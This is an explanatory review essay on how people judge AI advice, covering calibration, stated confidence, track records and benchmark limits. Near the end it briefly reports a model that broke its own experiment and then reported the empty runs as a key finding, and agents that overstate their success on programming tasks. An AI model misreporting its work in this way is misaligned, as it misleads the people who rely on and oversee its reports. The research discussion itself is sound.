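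The feedback was also unusually good, since it was immediate, correct and about one question at a time. A manager who compares each forecast with that month's sales gets similar feedback. Someone who asks an AI whether to change careers may wait years to see the outcome and still won't know how the other choice would have turned out.

### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

Earlier research suggested that people can learn how good an adviser is without seeing the right answers. In *Advice taking in decision making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to date historical events with help from advisers who gave a best guess and a range. The researchers found that advisers' reputations formed quickly and that a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain.

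Participants could also tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, and Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested three clues they might have used. A very wide range shows that an adviser is unsure. An implausible guess, such as 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution, shows that an adviser knows little about the subject. And a guess close to the truth can remind people of something they half know. Two-choice questions offer fewer such clues, because even a bad adviser has to choose between two answers the person already considers possible.

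In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) studied a more general clue, how often the adviser agrees with you. They showed 46 volunteers two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and asked which box held more. The volunteers then heard advice from one of four virtual advisers, two of them right 80% of the time and two right 60%. Half of the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

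After hundreds of trials, the more accurate advisers influenced people more than the less accurate ones did, both in the group that received feedback and in the group that didn't. There was no reliable difference in learning between the groups, but with 23 people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

Agreement can replace feedback here because accurate judges tend to agree with each other. Let a be the person's accuracy on two-choice questions and b the adviser's. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

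chance of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose the manager is right 70% of the time about whether monthly sales will exceed 100 heaters. An adviser that is right 80% of the time will agree with her in 62% of months, and one that is right 60% of the time will agree in 54%. She can tell which is better, but their agreement rates differ by only 8 points, while their accuracy differs by 20.

She can see the difference between the two advisers more easily if she gives more weight to agreement when she is confident. In months when she is 95% sure, and is in fact right 95% of the time, they will agree with her 77% and 59% of the time. She can even discover that an adviser is better than she is, because it will nearly always agree with her when she is sure and often disagree when she is guessing.

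This method fails when the manager and the adviser share an error. Suppose she compares two systems over 100 yes-or-no forecasts and gets 70 of them right herself. System A's errors are independent of hers. System B was built on the same sales file she reads, and both mistake one-time festival orders for ordinary demand. System B makes all 30 of her errors and ten more of its own.

| | System A | System B |
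|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 60 |
| Right when the manager is right | 56 | 60 |
| Wrong when the manager is wrong | 6 | 30 |
| Agrees with the manager | 62 | 90 |

If she never checks the outcomes, she will prefer System B, which agrees with her 90% of the time but is less accurate than she is and never corrects her mistakes. System A is right in 24 of the 38 cases where it disagrees with her, but without the outcomes, those disagreements look like System A's errors. Her confidence won't help her tell which of them is right either, if she feels just as sure when she is wrong about the festival orders.

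Jones and colleagues' experiments removed this clue. In the first four conversations, two of the participant's confident answers were right and two were wrong. The always-right assistant agreed with the two right answers and the never-right assistant with the two wrong ones, so both agreed with the participant half the time. The clue would have been weak on these questions anyway, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. When a person is right half the time, the formula gives 50% agreement for every adviser, however accurate.

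The two studies are therefore compatible. People who are usually right about a subject, and know when they are, can learn something about an adviser from whether it agrees with them, but people who are often confidently wrong need to see whether its advice turned out to be correct.

### Algorithm aversion

Research on algorithm aversion began with the worry that people who see a machine make mistakes will trust it too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as predicting from business school students' applications how well they had done. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts next to the actual results. Everyone then chose whether to be paid according to the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's results chose it less often, even when they had also seen it beat the person. They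 lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

The participants were right to notice the model's errors, but they should have compared it with the alternative before judging it. If the manager gives up on the forecasting system after it misses by eight heaters, she goes back to her own forecasts, which typically miss by ten.

Later studies support the finding only under some conditions. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) found that people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, and that a difference appeared only after people had become familiar with the advisers and seen them err. By contrast, *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) found that even after people saw a summary of an algorithm's errors, they followed it more than a person giving identical advice. This preference weakened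 when the performance information was more detailed.

Researchers have also tested remedies. Berger and colleagues found that showing people that an algorithm could learn from its mistakes offset the effect of familiarity. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and that these people made better forecasts as a result. A tight limit on adjustments prevents large mistakes, but it also stops people from adding important information that only they have. If the manager could change the system's forecast by only five heaters, she couldn't add the hotel's order for 15.

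The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues partly supports this. People reacted more strongly to a mixed record from the AI than from a person. But they followed an AI that had been right half the time at least as often as a person who had been right every time (55% compared with 51%). Strong reactions to a machine's errors therefore don't always lead people to prefer human advice. The studies also involved different choices. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants committed to one source for a series of forecasts, while Jones and colleagues' participants judged one answer after hearing an argument for it.

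### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

People also have to judge from an AI's success or failure on one task how well it will do on others. When judging another person, a task's difficulty is a good guide. Someone who can do calculus can probably add fractions, so a person who can't add fractions probably can't do calculus either. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people reason the same way about AI, which they call human projection.

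Researchers gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. The August 2023 version got 82% right and did about equally well on problems that people found easy and hard. Then 911 people predicted its success on individual problems. Their average prediction was 80%, close to its actual score, but they expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. A separate group of 222 people predicted another person's success and expected it to fall from 85% on the easiest problems to 30% on the hardest. People therefore expected the AI to struggle more with problems that humans find hard, but the drop they expected was only about half as large as the one they expected for another person.

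The same habit affected what people learned from the AI's results. Participants lowered their expectations for a different problem more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one, and raised them more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one. These inferences, though sensible about a student, were mistaken here because how well ChatGPT did on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it.

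Projection can persist through a lot of feedback. In another experiment, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a problem to an AI or a person, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded.

| Type of problem | People's success rate | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best policy is to give easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI. With equal numbers of each, this gets 72% right, compared with 66% for using the AI on everything. But when the AI had a name and typed its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for both types. They apparently reasoned that a system that does well on hard problems must also be better at easy ones. When the same AI was presented as a neutral "black box", only 15% used it for both, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%.

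Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real answers that other parents had rated as useless. Some of these mistakes seemed reasonable, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where in the car to install one. Others seemed bizarre, such as answering the same question with advice about baby food. Among parents who saw the reasonable mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the bizarre ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, and a bizarre mistake was weaker evidence of low quality than it would have been from a person.

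*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a later experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues, had 577 people use an AI to generate diagrams. The experimenters made the AI fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the AI less when it made more errors, but errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Projection may therefore depend on the task, or it may affect what people believe about an AI more than whether they use it.

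### From one answer to other subjects

Difficulty is only one basis for generalizing. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing an AI answer one question changes people's expectations about another, which they call the human generalization function. They collected 18,972 examples using questions from 79 kinds of task, including law and moral reasoning. In each, a person estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

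For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the adviser's answer to one did not change how people expected it to do on the other. A right answer about a television comedy, for instance, did not change their expectations about arithmetic. Wrong answers changed expectations more often than right ones. In a statistical model trained on the responses, the average chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

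People use these expectations to decide which tasks to give an AI, so a more capable system can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one AI that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users quickly learn to give the first system only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. They assume the second can do all mathematics, and if they give it equal numbers of the three kinds of problem, it gets a third of them wrong.

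Vafa and colleagues then compared the performance of eight language models with people's predicted expectations. GPT-4 matched the expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. It matched them worst when errors counted so heavily that a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on the AI, because its successes made people overconfident. But the eight scores were close together in the second case, and all of these models are now old. The comparison suggests that such a mismatch can happen, but it is weaker evidence that the mismatch affects today's systems.

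*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined how well people expected an AI to do on whole subjects rather than single questions. In the study, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Without feedback, they expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they had, and another person 0.8 more.

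Two-thirds of the participants saw the actual scores after each set. The researchers had chosen AI systems and people with similar accuracy on each subject, so participants should have ended up with similar estimates for both. Estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets, then changed slowly. After all 16 sets, participants' estimates were still about 0.6 questions per set higher for the more accurate AI systems than for equally accurate people.

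Participants also expected the AI's abilities in different subjects to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. They learned that the AI was better at some subjects than others, but they underestimated the size of the differences. Low scores in one subject lowered their estimates for the others, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low on average.

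This seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that seeing one answer usually doesn't change how people expect an AI to do on an unrelated question. But a score on 12 questions is much stronger evidence than one answer, and it can change a person's general impression of an AI. One wrong answer about garden chairs may not make the manager distrust the system's heater forecasts, but a season of bad chair forecasts could. Separate records for chairs and heaters would show her whether the system's accuracy on one is related to its accuracy on the other.

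## Does the AI's stated confidence help people decide when to follow it?

With separate records for heaters and chairs, the manager could rely on the system more for one than for the other, but she would still give every heater forecast the same weight. If the system also gives a confidence level with each forecast, she can change the weight from month to month. This helps only if the confidence level tends to be higher for right forecasts than for wrong ones and she knows how to use it.

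### What confidence adds to an accuracy figure

Suppose the manager can choose between two AI systems that predict whether each of the shop's products will meet its sales target. Both are well calibrated and right 80% of the time. The first always reports 80% confidence. The second reports 95% confidence on half of its forecasts and 65% on the rest. The manager's own forecasts are right 70% of the time, whatever confidence the AI reports.

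| Right answers in 200 forecasts | AI that always says 80% | AI that says 95% or 65% |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 160 | 160 |
| She follows the AI only when it is more likely to be right than she is | 160 | 165 |
| She follows the AI but finds out the true answer in 100 cases | 180 | 195 |

With the first AI, she should accept every answer, because 80% is always better than her 70%. With the second, she should accept the 95% answers and use her own judgment on the rest, which gets her five more right answers.

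Stated confidence helps her more when she is deciding which cases to check. Suppose she has time to settle half of the cases by phoning customers. She can't use the first AI's confidence to choose which half, so she will find about 20 of its 40 errors. The second AI makes 35 of its 40 errors when its stated confidence is 65%, and she can find all 35 by checking those cases.

The five extra right answers depend on her still being right 70% of the time when the AI is unsure. If those cases are also hard for her and she gets only 60% of them right, she should follow the AI on every case. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows mathematically that confidence also matters less as the AI improves. An AI that stated 99% confidence on half of its forecasts and 93% on the rest would be more accurate than the manager in both halves.

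Confidence can help with quantities in the same way. Suppose the system's typical error is 1 heater in half of the months and 7 in the others, which gives the same average squared error as a constant 5, and its stated confidence distinguishes the two kinds of month. If the manager's errors are independent of the system's and typically 10, the best weights on its forecast are 0.99 and 0.67. With these weights her typical error is 4.1, compared with 4.5 at a constant weight of 0.8.

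### An experiment with equally accurate assistants

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people can use this kind of information. They call an AI's discrimination its metacognitive sensitivity. In each of 100 rounds, the 110 participants watched colored dots for three seconds and judged which of four colors was the most common. They then saw an AI assistant's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer before learning which color was right. Each participant worked with one of five assistants.

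In theory, the best strategy is to find a switch point, the level of AI confidence at which the AI is exactly as likely to be right as you are. Below that point you keep your own answer, and above it you adopt the AI's. If your own chance of being right is h in every case,

joint accuracy = h × (share of cases below the switch point) + (share of cases in which the AI is above it and right)

The last column of the table applies Li and Steyvers's version of this formula to each group's accuracy before advice.

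| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Among the four assistants that were right 66% of the time, people's final accuracy rose from 67% to 78% as the assistant's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The fifth assistant was slightly less accurate than the people it advised, yet they did as well with it as with the best of the other four. It reported low confidence on nearly all of its errors, so people could follow it when it was right and rely on their own judgment otherwise.

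Each group had only 21 to 23 people, but the results are close to the formula's predictions. Participants had 100 rounds of immediate feedback to learn how reliable an assistant's confidence was. Someone who uses an AI without checking the outcomes doesn't get this feedback.

### When calibrated confidence misleads

Even a perfectly calibrated AI can mislead someone who trusts it more when it is more confident. Suppose the manager and the AI both use the October sales figures to predict whether November sales will exceed 100 heaters, but only she talks to customers. When the figures and the customers point in opposite directions, she is unsure. Forty such forecasts might turn out as follows:

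| Forecasts | October sales | Customers | Manager's probability | AI's probability | Times sales exceeded 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Strong | Keen | 90% | 60% | 9 |
| 10 | Strong | Not keen | 50% | 60% | 3 |
| 10 | Weak | Keen | 50% | 40% | 7 |
| 10 | Weak | Not keen | 10% | 40% | 1 |

The manager and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. If she ignores the AI and guesses when she is unsure, she will be right about 28 times out of 40. If she follows the AI when she is unsure, she will be right only 24 times. She would do best, with 32 right, by doing the opposite of what the AI suggests when she is unsure. This works because if she is unsure although the AI is optimistic, the customers must have been discouraging, and in this example customers are a better guide to sales than the October figures.

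Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that there are infinitely many situations like this, in which no rational person can make the best decisions even with a perfectly calibrated AI. They assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to act when the AI's confidence or the person's own confidence goes up. The cause is the same as in the no-free-lunch theorem. The AI's 60% is correct on average but not for the forecasts the manager is unsure about.

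Their solution is human alignment, which here means that the true chance of a yes never falls when either the AI or the person becomes more confident of a yes. Someone who trusts higher confidence more can then make the best decisions. One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the shop example, the manager would enter her own probability first, and when she was unsure, the AI would show 30% and 70% instead of 60% and 40%. The shop could also solve the problem by telling the AI what customers said.

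*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a calibrated AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The experiment varied how well the AI's confidence aligned with the players' own by biasing which cards they saw. Players whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often in the well-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned one.

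But those groups saw differently biased cards. In a fairer comparison, players saw cards with the same bias as the poorly aligned group's, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's confidence by multicalibration. This nearly halved the largest misalignment but improved players' final guesses by only about 2 points. Misalignment has been proven possible, but there is little evidence so far that correcting it helps much in practice.

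Alignment may also make it easier to learn how to use an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that, with alignment, the best rule is a single cutoff on the AI's confidence for each level of a person's own confidence. Someone who distinguishes five levels of their own confidence and ten of the AI's would need to learn five cutoffs, instead of the right decision for each of 50 combinations.

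### How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

A forecasting system can calculate its confidence from past errors, but chatbot users usually have only what the chatbot writes. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability of being right. Some questions were nearly impossible to answer without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

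Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. The one person who took the test, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, mainly because it was often very confident in wrong answers. Larger models had better scores than smaller ones from the same family. But Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so they don't show how much of this advantage came from better calibration.

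A model that is well calibrated on one set of questions may not be on another. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. Humanity's Last Exam is a much harder test, with 2,500 academic questions, and Scale AI uses models' stated confidence to calculate their calibration error on it. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 34% of the time and had a calibration error of 46 percentage points, according to Scale AI's February 2026 figures as reproduced in an encyclopedia article titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. An error that large must be mostly overconfidence, because the model got so few answers right.

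Models have also been overconfident about longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI agents estimated whether attempts at 100 programming tasks had succeeded. Each task required changes to several files.

| Model | Average predicted chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

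*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that several models became less overconfident after being given information about their past successes and failures, but none became fully calibrated. Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies and may do better.

The probabilities a model assigns to its answers can be more informative than the confidence it states. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, while confidence based on those probabilities differed by 3 to 11 points. The comparison favors the probabilities because the researchers had first adjusted them to match the models' accuracy. A user with a record of a model's accuracy could adjust its stated confidence in the same way, but only for tasks like those in the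 record.

### How readers interpret a model's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with the impression their answers give. In the first experiment, people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, each with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated it. The models' internal probabilities discriminated between right and wrong answers with a score of 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' estimates scored only about 0.60, not much better than chance. The explanations had not conveyed most of the information in the models' internal probabilities.

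In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Readers were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers analyzed only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

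Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, however. Most knew little about the subjects. When they rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only if the person has a better answer, can look one up or can decline to decide. Even for a well-informed reader, confidence with a discrimination of about 0.75 may not add much. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the assistant with a discrimination of 0.76 raised people's accuracy by 14 points, compared with 10 points for the assistant with uninformative confidence.

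A model's ordinary hedges are less reliable than wording that researchers have matched to its probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models' hedges don't reliably track their underlying certainty. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher probabilities than people do to both negative expressions, such as "unlikely", and positive ones. If a model writes "unlikely" for a 30% chance and the manager reads it as 20%, she will underestimate the risk even if the model's probability is right. A percentage avoids this misreading, and she can compare it with outcomes later.

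### Knowing one's own accuracy

The manager also needs to know how often she is right herself to decide whether an AI's 65% confidence is high enough to follow its advice. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) criticized earlier research for adjusting people's trust according to the AI's chance of being right while ignoring the people's own chance of being right.

People act on their own confidence, whether or not it is justified. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence on the study's rating scale reduced the odds that people would adopt a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Someone with a 50% chance of adopting it would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. Researchers had told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but participants were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers.

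Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured how much self-knowledge matters. They asked 732 people for the probability that each person in a set of photographs was over 21, and gave some participants a calibrated AI's probability for half of the photographs. They used photographs without AI help to measure each participant's ability and calibration, defined as how closely a participant's average confidence matched their overall accuracy.

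The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained a further 1.4 points. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. But 79.5% of people working alone were overconfident, and 68% of people using the AI did worse than they would have by copying it. Overconfident people lost more when the AI was right, because they overrode it, while underconfident people lost more when it was wrong.

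*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found a similar pattern among 227 radiologists, though the AI raised their accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 points more. With some other measures of calibration, the association was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Martin is also one of Caplin's coauthors. Neither study changed anyone's calibration, so neither shows whether training people to know their own accuracy would help them use AI.

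Zonca and colleagues' participants still gave their own judgment too much weight when they were shown their own accuracy next to the AI's. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which exercises such as considering why one might be wrong, or thinking in terms of bets, improved people's reliance on AI but were not enough on their own. Accurate feedback on calibration also often requires 100 or more judgments per person. The manager's 24 forecasts could show that she is badly overconfident, but not by exactly how much.

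*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgment moves toward the AI's stated confidence. If the manager is right 70% of the time but feels 90% sure, seeing an AI's stated confidence of 75% will bring hers closer to her actual accuracy. If she feels 80% sure, seeing a stated confidence of 95% will make her more overconfident.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested whether this effect could teach people better calibration. 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They first practiced with the correct answers, then with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally worked without help. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated and therefore more extreme probabilities, and the third saw only the AI's verdicts.

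Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. In the researchers' statistical model, a 90% answer from these participants corresponded to a true chance of about 68% before they saw the AI and 77% afterward. They seem mostly to have learned to give less extreme answers, since their ability to tell the cells apart did not clearly improve more than the other groups' did. So the way of stating the AI's confidence that most improves people's own calibration may not be the one that best helps them decide when to follow the AI.

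### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Sometimes neither the person nor the AI knows the answer, and the best decision is to give none. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*) studied how AI advice affects people's willingness to do this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

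In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% of those who could consult it. In a repetition, the rates were 44% and 3%. The AI reduced declining just as much when its answer appeared automatically. Across the later experiments, when nothing was at stake, people without the AI were right on 27.5% of questions and those with it on 9.2%, so the AI must have replaced some right answers as well as some admissions of ignorance. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

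Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one, with no charge for declining to answer. In one, reminders of the payments raised the share who declined from 2% to 8% among people with the AI and from 32% to 41% among those without it. At those rates, people with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without it. The payments did make people consult the AI less often and override it more.

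The researchers deliberately chose questions the AI would get wrong, so these experiments don't show that access to AI generally makes people less accurate. If the AI were usually right, answering more questions would be sensible. Participants also had no track record to consult and no feedback to show them that the AI was unreliable. The researchers did not vary how confident the AI sounded, so nobody yet knows whether an honest confidence rating of 20% next to each answer would have made people more willing to say they didn't know.

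## How much does a track record prove about the next case?

A track record is a sample of an adviser's work. Even if the manager knows every past outcome and future cases are of the same kind, a sample leaves some doubt about the adviser's true accuracy, the share of cases it would get right in the long run.

Suppose the shop's AI system has predicted 100 times whether a product would meet its sales target, and was right 95 times. The usual calculation starts by treating every true accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the true accuracy is p, the chance of 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones is proportional to p⁹⁵ × (1 − p)⁵. This is about 160 times as high when p is 0.95 as when p is 0.85, so after seeing the record she should consider 0.95 about 160 times as likely as 0.85. Weighting every possible accuracy in this way gives a 95% chance that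 the true figure lies between 0.89 and 0.98. The chance that the next prediction is right is an average over all the possibilities:

(right answers + 1) / (cases + 2) = 96/102 = 94%

| Record | Chance that the next case is right | 95% range for the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 of 24 | 88% | 0.74 to 0.97 |
| 95 of 100 | 94% | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 0.93 to 0.96 |

With two years of monthly predictions, the manager can tell that the system is much better than a coin toss, but not whether it is wrong one month in four or one month in 30.

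### Comparing two advisers

Telling two good advisers apart takes far more cases than most people would guess. Suppose the shop's present system is right 85% of the time and a rival is right 90% of the time. The manager wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a risk of only 5% of seeing one if the systems are in fact equal. She then needs

cases per system = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

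At one prediction a month, that would take 57 years. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes nearly four times as many cases.

She can save some of this effort by giving both systems the same questions, because a question that both get right or both get wrong doesn't help tell them apart. If their errors have a correlation of about 0.5, roughly 340 shared questions are enough. If the errors are independent, sharing the questions saves nothing.

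Counting more products adds less evidence than it seems to. Thirty products over 24 months make 720 predictions, but one warm November can make the predictions for all the winter products wrong at once. If errors within a month have a correlation of just 0.2, the 720 predictions contain about as much information as 106 independent ones.

These numbers are for someone who wants to be sure. If the two systems cost the same and the manager has to pick one, she should pick the one with the better record, however short, and keep scoring both.

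### Rare disasters

Sometimes the manager worries less about the average error than about one terrible order. If the system fails in a share f of cases, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. So after n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". After 300 clean cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To bound it at 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 clean cases.

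Suppose a misplaced decimal point would cost the shop $50,000. After 300 clean orders, the expected loss from such mistakes could still be as much as $500 per order. Limiting order size would deal with this risk much sooner than waiting for another 29,700 clean orders.

Engineers met the same problem with aircraft software, which was commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of failure-free operation, or more than 300 years for 1,000 computers running continuously. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) therefore argued that testing alone can't establish such reliability. It also pointed out that a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running for as long again. The uniform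 prior gives the same answer, since after 300 clean cases, the chance that the next 300 will also be clean is 301/601, or about 50%.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In the United States, about 1.09 people died in road accidents for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, and the software would change many times before then. Injuries are more common, so a similar demonstration for them takes only about 3.9 million miles. Common, minor failures can therefore warn of rare, serious ones, but only if the two have the same causes. For example, a system that is often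 off by five heaters isn't especially likely to misplace a decimal point.

### When the next cases are different

The calculations so far assume that future cases come from the same mix as past ones. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time in ordinary months and 60% of the time in unusual ones, and that 10 of the 100 months in its record were unusual. Its expected accuracy on that mix is 91.5%. If the manager starts to consult it only when she is unsure, and half of those months are unusual, its accuracy falls to 77.5%, although the system has not changed. She could predict this drop if she scored the two kinds of month separately. But a record of 6 right out of 10 unusual months is compatible with a true accuracy from 31% to 83%.

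Most buyers of AI systems have even less information than that about their own cases. They rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Epoch AI combines many of these into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie for first place. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

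A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the criteria on which Epoch would judge an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. In an earlier round of the tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

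Hong and colleagues give several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and work. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people. Developers also sometimes train models for the test. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that called for judgment.

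The 17-point gap applies to one organization's work, and the October round covered only five categories of task, so a different employer might find a smaller gap or the opposite order. The gap is still a good reason not to choose between two models by their position on an index. An overall score can also hide differences between its component benchmarks. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The software engineering scores would have been more useful to someone buying a programming assistant.

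A benchmark can also use realistic cases but judge them by a different standard from the buyer's. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software projects and uses automated tests to decide whether a model's code change solves each one. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organization METR, compared those tests with the judgment of four people who maintain such projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by people that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%. Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. Some rejected changes had bad style, while others broke other code or did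 not fix the problem.

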